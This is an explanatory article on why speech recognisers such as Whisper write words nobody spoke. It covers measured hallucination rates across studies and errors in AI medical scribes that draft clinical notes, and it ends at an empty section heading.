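# When speech transcription systems report what they expect as what they heard

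## How does a speech recogniser turn sound into text, and where do its expectations enter?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the use of computer programs, called speech recognisers, to convert recorded speech into text. These programs produce video captions, dictated letters, commands for voice assistants and, increasingly, doctors' notes. The sound alone is often not enough to identify what a speaker said, because people mumble, rooms are noisy and many words sound alike. Recognisers therefore also use learned expectations about which words tend to follow which. These expectations can help a recogniser identify a mumbled "peanut" before "butter", but they can also cause it to transcribe words that nobody spoke.

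In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts of this recording began "Take the bread and add butter." The April transcript then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript instead added an instruction to dip "2 or 3 sticks" in "the mixed egg wash".

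"Take" is wrong, but the speaker said "pick", which also has one syllable and ends in a k sound. A wrong word that sounds like what the speaker said is a mishearing. Koenecke and colleagues also report a closer match in sound, "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". The mixing bowl and the egg wash correspond to no sound in the audio. Text with no phonetic counterpart in the audio is a hallucination, and Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, gave essentially this test to the annotators of their collection of recogniser errors. The distinction matters to anyone who has only the transcript, because most readers will easily correct "orchestra violence" but have no reason to suspect a fluent line of recipe.

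Recognisers also fail by repeating words and by omitting them. Looping is repeating a word or phrase more times than the speaker said it, as in "Welcome to Amsterdam to Amsterdam to Amsterdam", the example in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025). It overlaps with hallucination when the repeated phrase is invented, which Barański and colleagues call "looping hallucination". Deletion is leaving out words the speaker said. Whisper sometimes drops the first or last few words of a segment, which its developers, Radford, Kim and colleagues, list among its persistent faults in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022).

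Researchers define hallucination differently, so their counts are not always comparable. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024) counts any sufficiently long run of consecutive wrong, added or missing words, including a dropped sentence. The labelling scheme in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) excludes omissions, sound-alike errors and meaningless repetition. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, are stricter still and require the output to be both fluent and unrelated in meaning to the speech. In their example, an audiobook line about a Captain Lake who no longer looks like a London dandy was transcribed as a conversation between a girl called Annabel and her aunt. That definition might well exclude the mixing bowl, since softened butter is close in subject to bread and peanut butter. The phonetic test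 catches it, which matters because readers are least likely to notice an invention that stays on topic.

### The older design: two models and Bayes' rule

The design that dominated speech recognition by the 1990s kept sound and expectation in separate components. It treated transcription as a question of probability: of all the word sequences the speaker might have uttered, which is the most probable, given this recording? Bayes' rule, a basic theorem about conditional probability, splits the answer into parts:

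P(words | audio) = P(audio | words) × P(words) / P(audio)

The vertical bar reads "given". P(audio) is the same for every candidate sentence, so it cannot change the ranking, and the system can ignore it. What remains is a product of two factors:

P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the acoustic evidence, which is how likely the microphone would have been to pick up this sound if someone had said these words. An acoustic model supplies it, with the help of a pronunciation dictionary. The second factor is the language prior, the probability of the words before the audio is considered. A language model supplies this prior, and in the systems that Maas (2025) describes in *Speech Recognition Introduction*, it estimates how probable each word is given the preceding word or words.

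Engineers trained the two models independently and combined them afterwards, as *Modeling Spoken Information Queries for Virtual Assistants* (2023) explains. This meant that the language model could learn from ordinary text, which is plentiful, and only the acoustic model needed expensive recordings with matching transcripts.

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the factors interact. Suppose a speaker says "the violins stopped", and a recogniser for news broadcasts has narrowed the phrase down to either that or "the violence stopped". The second phrase is nine times as common in news text, so the prior favours it by 9 to 1. The prior stays fixed throughout the example, and only the quality of the recording changes.

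| Recording | Acoustic evidence, violins : violence | Language prior, violins : violence | Product | Probability of "violins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 20 : 9 | 69% |
| Muffled | 2 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 2 : 9 | 18% |
| Drowned in noise | 1 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 1 : 9 | 10% |

With a clear recording, the acoustic evidence outweighs the prior and the transcript is correct. In the muffled recording, the sound still favours the correct word by two to one, but the prior outweighs it and the recogniser outputs "violence". When noise drowns out the word, the acoustic evidence is equal for both candidates, so the result is the prior: 10 per cent for the correct word and 90 per cent for "violence".

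The system is working as designed in the lower two rows. If the 9 to 1 prior is accurate for these broadcasts, "violence" is the better guess, and over many such recordings it will be right more often than wrong. But the finished transcript doesn't show that the word was a guess. In this older design, an engineer could at least inspect the two factors separately. *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (2020), which reviews this history, credits the Bayesian scheme with a clear theoretical framework for keeping the acoustic model and the language model apart.

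### Whisper's design: an encoder and a decoder

Whisper has no separate acoustic model and no separate language model. It is one neural network in two halves. The encoder turns audio into internal numerical representations, and the decoder writes text from them one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI trained both halves together on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Radford and colleagues and the textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the steps:

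1. The software cuts the recording into windows of 30 seconds.
2. Every 10 milliseconds it measures how much energy the sound has in each of a set of frequency bands, using a slice of audio 25 milliseconds long. The 2022 paper gives 80 bands, and the textbook gives 128. A full window yields 3,000 such measurements, which together form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound over time.
3. Two small preliminary layers compress these to 1,500 vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds. The encoder then recomputes each vector using information from the whole window, so that the representation of one syllable can reflect what comes before and after it.
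4. The decoder starts from a few control tokens, which specify such things as the language and whether to transcribe or translate. It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Two inputs feed that computation: the encoder's vectors, weighted by their relevance at this point through a mechanism called cross-attention, and all the tokens so far.
5. The software selects a token, in the simplest setting the most probable one, and adds it to the text. Step 4 then runs again with the longer text as input, until the decoder produces a token that marks the end of the transcript.

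After that the window moves forward. The transcript of the previous window can go into the decoder as additional context for the next.

Write X for the audio and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens. The probability of a whole transcript is then a product with one term per token:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

After the first token, every term is conditioned on both the audio and the earlier text, so no term represents either one alone. In the peanut-butter transcript from April, the probability of "bowl" was computed from both the recording and the words "In a large mixing". Almost any English speaker could finish that phrase without the audio.

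Expectation therefore enters at every token, by design. Radford and colleagues call their decoder an "audio-conditional language model". They trained it with earlier transcript text in its input, in the hope that it would learn to use the wider context to resolve ambiguous audio. Jurafsky and Martin note that encoder-decoder recognisers in general implicitly learn a language model from their training transcripts.

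Because an encoder-decoder merges the evidence from the sound with the prior, its output doesn't show how much each contributed. In the muffled recording, "violence" came out at 82 per cent because a prior of 9 to 1 outweighed sound that favoured "violins". If the speaker in another recording really does say "violence", the sound favours that word by 9 to 2 and the prior is neutral, the result is again 82 per cent. The older design would give a different pair of factors for each recording, while an encoder-decoder would return only the 82 per cent for both.

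*End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) of designs that do the whole task in one network, calls the hidden prior an "internal language model". The prior remains in the network, but researchers have to estimate it indirectly. According to the survey, a single network can be trained towards a single objective, but its built-in prior comes only from the transcripts that accompany training audio. Prabhavalkar and colleagues consider it unclear whether separating the components, as older systems did, helped or hurt accuracy.

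Other current designs combine audio and text differently. A transducer has an audio encoder and a second network that processes only the text so far, and it combines their outputs into one probability. It suits live transcription because it can produce text while the speaker is still talking. Other recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes failures in which the linguistic priors of these recognisers override the available acoustic evidence.

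Whisper's decoder also judges whether a window contains speech at all. OpenAI trained it to produce a special "no speech" token for silence, room tone, music or noise, where the correct transcript is empty. As Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the component that writes the text therefore also provides the evidence for rejecting it. The alternative is a voice activity detector (VAD), a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Some transcription systems run one first and pass only the marked parts to the recogniser.

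Many systems also attach a confidence score to their output, meant to indicate how likely a transcribed word or segment is to be correct. For Whisper, this score is usually the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities, as Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. These are the same probabilities as before, which already combine sound and expectation.

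### Word error rate, and what it can hide

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the output with a correct transcript, finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other, and divides:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

In the April transcript of the peanut-butter recording, Whisper substituted "take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut", and inserted nine more words, the whole mixing-bowl sentence. The correct transcript has six words, so these 11 errors give a word error rate of 183 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because a recogniser can insert any number of words.

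An invented sentence stands out in the error rate for a single short recording, but evaluators usually report one rate for a whole test set. If a recogniser makes 500 ordinary errors in a 10,000-word set, its error rate is 5 per cent, and the nine invented words raise it to only 5.09 per cent. A recogniser that instead wrote "a" for "the" nine more times would get the same score, because the formula gives every word equal weight. Koenecke and colleagues object to the measure because two systems can have comparable error rates even when one of them attributes to people statements they never made.

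An utterance can have a low word error rate and still contain invented text. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in utterances with a rate as low as 6.25 per cent, or one wrong word in sixteen.

Frieske and Shi tested word error rate by training five recognisers. They trained one on audiobook speech with its proper transcripts, and the other four on the same material plus recordings deliberately paired with the wrong text. On clean test speech, the properly trained model had a word error rate of 7.27 per cent. The contaminated models had rates of 6.99, 8.47, 10.71 and 16.78 per cent, so one of them did better than the properly trained model. Frieske and Shi conclude that word error rate cannot be used to distinguish models that hallucinate from models that do not. Their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, since the worst of the four models does stand out, but a good score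 clearly does not guarantee that the training went well.

The formula also fails when nobody speaks, because the correct transcript has no words and calculating the rate would mean dividing by zero. A test set made up entirely of speech avoids this problem, but it can't show what the recogniser writes when there is nothing to transcribe.

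## How often do recognisers write words that nobody said?

Published rates for a single model, Whisper large-v3, run from well under 1 per cent of recordings to all of them. Researchers have tested it on audiobooks, court hearings, music and jackhammer noise, and they disagree about whether a stray full stop counts as a failure, so no rate means much without an account of how it was measured.

### Interviews with and without aphasia

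A much-cited figure comes from the interviews in which Whisper invented the mixing bowl. Koenecke and colleagues took the interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and control speakers without it. The 437 participants answered standard questions, retold fairy tales and described pictures. Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of these recordings into the 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long.

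To find invented text, Koenecke and colleagues compared the April and May transcripts and picked out segments where the two differed by several tokens and were longer than what the speaker had said. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all segments. They call this a likely undercount. The method misses invented text that was the same in both transcripts, and the count excludes text in languages that nobody was speaking.

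The 187 segments yielded 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 per cent of those as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 per cent of the 312, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 per cent, and false authority, such as a web link or a YouTuber's sign-off, in 8 per cent. One speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". The 38 per cent describes the transcripts' content and doesn't measure actual damage, because nobody in the study was relying on them.

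Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper hallucinated on 1.7 per cent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent from controls. The gap widened slightly, to 1.8 against 1.1 per cent, when they compared speakers matched for age, education and other traits. They suspected that pauses contributed to the difference. A voice activity detector found no voice in 41 per cent of the audio from speakers with aphasia, against 15 per cent for controls, and in a regression, a larger share of non-vocal time was associated with a higher chance of hallucination.

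The link between non-vocal time and hallucination is real but modest. Based on the regression's coefficients, raising the share of non-vocal time from the controls' average to the average for speakers with aphasia multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 1.3, while ten more spoken words multiply them by about 1.75. Within each group, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more non-vocal time than the rest: 42.4 against 40.6 per cent for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2 against 15.4 per cent for controls.

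In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 segments that had produced hallucinations, and only 12 still did. Some would have had none this time anyway, because hallucinations vary from run to run. But a segment that failed in one of the spring runs also failed in the other about four times in five, so chance alone cannot explain a fall to 12. They attribute the fall to updates to Whisper in late November. They also re-ran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new hallucination. The 1.4 per cent rate therefore describes OpenAI's service as it was in spring 2023.

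Koenecke and colleagues put the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed through two Google recognisers and those of Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. None of these produced a comparable hallucination, and they concluded that the problem was, for the time being, specific to OpenAI. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the other systems did not share Whisper's failures. Finding any failures of their own would have required the same search through their transcripts of all 13,140 segments.

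### Recordings with no speech in them

If a recording contains no speech, any words in its transcript are invented, so researchers can count these errors without having anyone listen. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of short YouTube clips, and the rest included city noise, synthetic noise and silence. The researchers excluded any file whose labels suggested a voice. They also excluded all music, because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumentals. Whisper produced words for 121,378 files, or 40.3 per cent.

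The recogniser often wrote the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8 per cent of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.3 per cent. The next most common were "so" (3.8), "thank you for watching" (2.6), "the" (2.5), "you" (2.2), "oh" (1.8), "okay" (0.9), "I'm sorry" (0.8) and "oh my god" (0.7). Together, these ten made up just over half of the hallucinations. Less common ones included "meow", "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and a credit for subtitles by the Amara.org community. About a third of the hallucinations were texts that appeared only once in the experiment.

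Clip length also affects the rate. Barański and colleagues cropped or repeated 200 of the files to fixed lengths. Whisper hallucinated on 52.1 per cent of the one-second versions, 11.6 per cent at ten seconds, 27.4 per cent at 20 and 62.3 per cent at 30. When a resized clip set off a hallucination, the text usually differed from what the original recording had produced, so the sound alone doesn't determine the phrase. These percentages may not carry over to other material. In a separate test on 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips, the rates ranged from 31 to 49 per cent depending on the type of sound, compared with 11.6 per cent for the resized clips of that length.

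Clear speech elsewhere in a recording does little to prevent hallucinations. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise before the speech, after it, or on both sides. One-second additions caused detectable hallucinations in only 0.3 per cent of files, but the rate rose to 11.9 per cent with 10 seconds, 27.8 per cent with 20 and 44.5 per cent with 30. Silence caused hallucinations nearly as often as noise, in 17.1 per cent of files overall compared with 21.1 per cent. These counts include only loops and phrases from a list that the team had already compiled, so they would miss any other invented text.

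*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports much higher rates for the same model. Large-v3 wrote words on 61.9 per cent of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0 per cent of 600 music clips and 89.9 per cent of 1,168 clips of other sounds whose labels ruled out a voice. It wrote something on every clip, even if only a full stop. The older large-v2 did worse, writing words on 85.7, 98.7 and 98.8 per cent of the same three sets. Large-v3-turbo, a version with a much smaller decoder, did slightly better than large-v3, at 59.5, 96.7 and 80.7 per cent.

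The room-tone figure is rough because it is based on 26 failures among 42 clips. The music figure may be somewhat too high as a measure of invented words, since some of the words could be lyrics if any of the tracks had vocals.

Turbo's small advantage disappears on repeated speech. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips that repeat a word or phrase a known number of times, then compared that number with the count in each transcript. In the worst 5% of clips, turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording contained. At the same 5% cutoff, large-v3 wrote the correct number, a ratio of 1.00.

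### One model, one set of clips, five rates

Part of the gap between 40 and 90 per cent comes from the choice of sounds. Comparing results on the same sounds helps show how much the counting rules contribute. Several teams have run large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a public collection of 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. They include Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, and Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*.

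| Study | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output at all | 99.97% |
| Shankar and colleagues | Any output, including punctuation alone | 98.00% |
| Aparin and colleagues | The clip passes Whisper's own filter as speech | about 95% |
| Shankar and colleagues | Output with at least one word | 89.18% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Any text left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% |

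Shankar and colleagues calculated both rates from the same transcripts. Nearly nine percentage points of the difference come from outputs with no words in them, such as a lone full stop. Counting such outputs raises the rate on Zolkepli's room tone from 61.9 to 100 per cent.

Differences in filtering account for more of the spread. Whisper's standard software can discard a transcript when the decoder gives the "no speech" token a probability above a threshold, normally 0.6. Aparin and colleagues describe a rule that discards a transcript only when the no-speech probability is high and the average token probability is low, so a hallucination with high token probabilities gets through. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe a filter that uses the no-speech probability alone. That rule removes more text, which is probably one reason their rate is the lowest in the table.

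The choice of threshold affects the hallucination rate. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested Whisper medium, a smaller model, at different thresholds and averaged the results over three collections of non-speech sound. The hallucination rate was 13.08 per cent at 0.4 and 42.75 per cent at 0.7, where the software requires stronger evidence before it discards anything.

Users may not have the filters at all. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, which companies use to run models in production, offers none of Whisper's filtering thresholds. Other settings also affect the rate. Software can track several candidate transcripts at once instead of always taking the most probable next token. In the experiment with padded speech, increasing the number of candidates from one to five raised the rate from 19.5 to 28.2 per cent.

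A rate near 100 per cent also often sounds worse than the errors it counts. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Whisper transcribed 55.2 per cent of the city sounds as "so", and only 8.5 per cent of its hallucinations ran to more than five tokens. Koenecke and colleagues mostly counted whole invented phrases and sentences, so their 1.4 per cent measures something quite different from the 99.97 per cent from UrbanSound8K.

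### What cutting the audio hides

Most collections for training and testing recognisers consist of speech already cut out of longer recordings, without the pauses, the hold music or the minutes before a meeting starts. To measure how much this matters, Zolkepli ran large-v3 over several collections and kept clips where the transcript either repeated a token six or more times in a row or contained words even though a voice activity detector found no speech.

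| Collection | Material | Share of clips kept |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings, recorded from a distance | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Company conference calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio with unreliable transcripts | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
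| People's Speech, "clean" part | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, but their rates differ by a factor of more than 130. Zolkepli attributes GigaSpeech's low rate to how its makers cut the recordings. AudioSet also contains many clips with no speech, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting, but it does show that a test on neatly cut segments can make the problem look negligible. A recogniser transcribing a raw phone call will have to process audio that such a test leaves out.

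Another reason the rates for the speech collections are low is that Zolkepli's rule doesn't count invented phrases that appear beside real speech, such as the mixing bowl. It excludes them because finding them would require a listener or a trustworthy transcript.

Zolkepli also assembled 4,421 real recordings in which the detector found no speech, and all three OpenAI models wrote words for practically every one. This was largely to be expected of large-v3, because he had searched the collections for clips on which that model failed. The result is more informative about large-v2 and turbo, which wrote words over the same noises. The models had loops in common much less often, with turbo looping on only 17.2 per cent of the clips where large-v3 had looped.

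### Speech unlike an audiobook

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* tests how often recognisers invent words when a recording does contain speech. Its full test covers some 20 models and more than a dozen collections of recordings, with up to 1,000 clips from each collection. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, compared each transcript with the correct text and classified the errors, without access to the audio.

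Large-v3 hallucinated on 0.3 per cent of clips from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. The rate was 4.5 per cent for medical consultations, 10.1 per cent for the AMI meetings, 15.4 per cent for hearings at the US Supreme Court and 17.6 per cent for air traffic control. It reached 49.8 per cent on recordings with noise designed to mislead recognisers. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* also measured how far each collection lies from LibriSpeech, using a network's internal representations of the recordings. Hallucination rates rose with this distance (a correlation of 0.91).

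The ordering of these collections is more trustworthy than the individual percentages. On a sample of 500 transcripts with many errors, two human reviewers agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o mini agreed with a human 60 per cent of the time. In a later test against human labels, fewer than a third of the transcripts that GPT-4o mini flagged contained a hallucination. GPT-4o mini's figure of 10.1 per cent for the AMI meetings is also well above the 2.94 per cent from Zolkepli's rule, though that rule was bound to find less because it looks only for loops and for words over silence.

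*Hallucination Benchmark* (2025) replaces the single rate with SHALLOW, a set of lexical, phonetic, morphological and semantic scores that profile a recogniser's errors. These scores follow the word error rate closely when a recogniser does well, but much less closely when it does badly. Word error rate is therefore least informative about the kind of error on difficult recordings, where the results above suggest that invented text is most common. The SHALLOW scores can't be compared with the other figures here because they don't count how many transcripts contain invented text.

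### Recognisers from other companies

Recognisers other than OpenAI's Whisper also hallucinate. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Meta's SeamlessM4T hallucinated on 46.2 per cent of the meeting clips, more than four times the rate of Whisper large-v3. Wang and colleagues found that Conformer-CTC, an Nvidia recogniser without a decoder of Whisper's type, wrote something on 13.52 per cent of the UrbanSound8K clips, compared with 99.97 per cent for Whisper.

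Newer systems have the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper model, includes a test on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2 per cent of the recordings, and FunASR for 29.3 per cent. The paper describes these models as fine-tuned, or given additional training, so the released versions may behave differently.

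The best evidence on recognisers from different companies comes from people who listened to the recordings. For HALAS, Barański and colleagues ran seven recognisers on Earnings-22, which holds 119 hours of earnings calls by speakers from 27 countries. Two annotators independently compared every selected transcript with the audio and marked the hallucinations, and a third settled disagreements. HALAS contains 3,611 clips and excludes those without speech, so the hallucinations occurred while somebody was talking.

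| Recogniser | Clips with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper large-v2 | 21.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B | 33.6% |
| Nvidia Parakeet-TDT, version 2 | 33.7% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% |

Canary is an encoder-decoder like Whisper, but Parakeet is a transducer, so hallucination isn't confined to one design. All seven recognisers had thirteen hallucinated words and phrases in common, including "you", "okay", "thank you" and "question". On average, a recogniser's ten most common phrases made up 55 per cent of its hallucinations, similar to the result of the earlier experiment on noise.

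Many of these are small insertions, but not all are harmless. Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade their severity. It rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations from large-v3, CrisperWhisper and Parakeet as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker meant. The share was above 38 per cent for large-v2 and the two Canary models.

The rates in the table don't show how often recognisers hallucinate in everyday use, because Barański and colleagues wanted many hallucinations to study and chose the clips on which the seven recognisers disagreed most. The ranking may also be skewed, since a recogniser that often disagrees with the other six brings more of its own failures into the sample. Zolkepli's automatic search of the same earnings calls, using large-v3, kept only 0.39 per cent of clips.

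The HALAS labels give a rough minimum rate of hallucination for the whole Earnings-22 collection. The annotated clips are about 6 per cent of its 57,390 segments. Even if no other segment contained a hallucination, the ones the annotators found would affect between 1 and 3 per cent of the collection, depending on the recogniser.

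## What has happened when doctors rely on automatic transcripts?

By 2024, hospitals were using software built on OpenAI's Whisper model to transcribe consultations, although the company warned against using the model in "high-risk domains". Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported this for the Associated Press in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, after interviewing more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

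These are individual accounts, with no description of how anyone counted. They look much worse than the 1.4 per cent that Koenecke and colleagues measured for segments of about one sentence, but transcript length could explain much of the gap. If each sentence independently had a 1.4 per cent chance of containing invented text, 76 per cent of 100-sentence transcripts would contain some.

Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, made the medical software. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits. The software erased the original audio for what Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, called "data safety reasons." Burke and Schellmann report no case in which one of the software's transcripts harmed a patient, though medical confidentiality makes such cases hard to find.

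The recording is the only independent evidence of what a transcript should contain. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." If a line looks odd, someone with the recording can play it back or run a second recogniser on it. Without the recording, the people who were in the room have to rely on memory, and they may recall the gist of the visit but not whether the dose was 15 milligrams or 50. They also have to suspect the line before they check it, which is unlikely if an invented sentence fits the consultation.

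Nabla replied that it was not using Whisper as OpenAI had released it. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Nabla (2024) said it had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, based on Whisper and trained on 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. According to TechYes (2024), Nabla also said that its transcripts do not go directly into the patient record. It said a language model first checks the facts against the transcript and the patient's context, and accepts only those with "definitive proof".

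Checking the note against the transcript can catch a fact that the note-writing software added. It is much less useful for catching a sentence that the speech recogniser invented, because that sentence is already in the transcript and the note will match it. Only a conflict with other information about the patient would expose the error.

Nabla also ran its recogniser on the 187 recordings that had made Whisper hallucinate in the study by Koenecke and colleagues. *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (Nabla, 2024) reports that the model was immune to those failures. This tests the recogniser alone, but the test is weak because it used only recordings on which another model had failed, and they were research interviews, not consultations.

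OpenAI said it was continually working to reduce hallucinations. Its policies prohibit customers of its online service from using Whisper in certain high-stakes decisions. OpenAI only recommends against high-risk uses of the downloadable version, which anyone can build into a product.

### Two stages, and errors from either

Nabla makes an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Nabla's *How we built the best speech to text engine for medical encounters* describes how a recogniser turns the audio into a transcript and a large language model then writes a structured note from it. Abridge, another scribe maker, describes the same two components in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*.

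The recogniser can get words wrong, invent them or leave them out. The language model can then omit, change or invent facts, even if the transcript is perfect. A doctor who reads only the finished note usually can't tell which stage went wrong.

In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that this could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. The recogniser may have invented an answer that the language model copied, or it may have left a gap that the language model filled. Either way, the note contains the same false allergy, and nothing in it prompts the doctor to ask again.

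The language model that writes the clinical note can also hide the recogniser's errors. Suppose the recogniser had written "yes, aspirin, thanks for watching" in place of the inaudible answer. Anyone reading that transcript would notice the YouTube sign-off and distrust the words beside it. The language model would leave out the sign-off and keep the aspirin, so the note's reader would have no such warning. This editing often helps, because a language model can correct an obvious mishearing from context, but it also makes the remaining errors more fluent and harder to spot.

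### Three commercial scribes on the same consultations

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of these consultations, 57 were British ones between real clinicians and actors, 45 were American simulations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes, and the researchers measured errors in those finished notes.

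A language model searched the notes in twelve passes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it kept 5,898 as important enough to review. Two models from different companies then compared each one with the note and a transcript of the consultation, under instructions to reject it if they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived affected 177 notes, or 31.3 per cent. Many findings describe the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors.

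Scribe A received transcripts instead of audio, so its errors can only have come from writing the note.

| Scribe | Input | What the test covers | Notes | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transcript | Note-writing only | 282 | 21.3% |
| B | Audio | Recogniser and note-writing | 141 | 40.4% |
| C | Audio | Recogniser and note-writing | 142 | 42.3% |

Subtracting the first rate from the other two doesn't show how much the recogniser contributed, because the three products also differ in their language models and note formats. Measuring the recogniser's share would require running one product twice, once from audio and once from a correct transcript.

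The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. It also replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. Cetraben and cetirizine sound alike, so a mishearing is plausible, but the note alone can't confirm it. Another 93 findings concerned invented names or sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

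Other errors seem to come from the language model rather than the speech recogniser. In 42 findings from ten remote consultations, Scribes B and C recorded patients' own descriptions as if they were the results of a physical examination. During one telephone call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but Scribe C still produced an examination section describing the rash. Scribe A repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the doctor had given the patient, which accounted for 53 findings.

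The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many clinics would supply the name, sex and date. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the overall rate falls from 31.3 to 24.8 per cent.

How strictly the reviewers judged matters far more. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed the findings from 115 of the notes, using one of the same models but asking only whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected, however minor. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8 per cent under the original procedure to 96.5 per cent. The "one note in three" figure therefore covers only notes with an error that remained after a determined attempt to dismiss it.

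Two clinicians checked small samples of the findings. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. They also accepted all 13 rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in. The strict count may well be too low, therefore, but the review is a weak test of whether the findings are correct, because the two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though they have published their method and findings.

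### Evidence on each stage alone

Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) studied the note-writing stage in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, the source of some widely quoted low error rates. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of them, and omissions affecting 3.45 per cent of the transcript sentences. The researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company that makes a scribe.

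These rates are per sentence, so they are closer to the results of Fox and colleagues than they appear. If each sentence independently had a 1.47 per cent chance of containing a hallucination, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. The study can't show how often a speech recogniser invents words, because its language models were given text.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* reports that Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 4.5 per cent of medical-consultation clips. This figure is for the recogniser alone and relies on unreliable labels from GPT-4o mini. It also comes from a general-purpose model, not one that a scribe maker has trained further on medical speech.

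### Reports from patients and auditors

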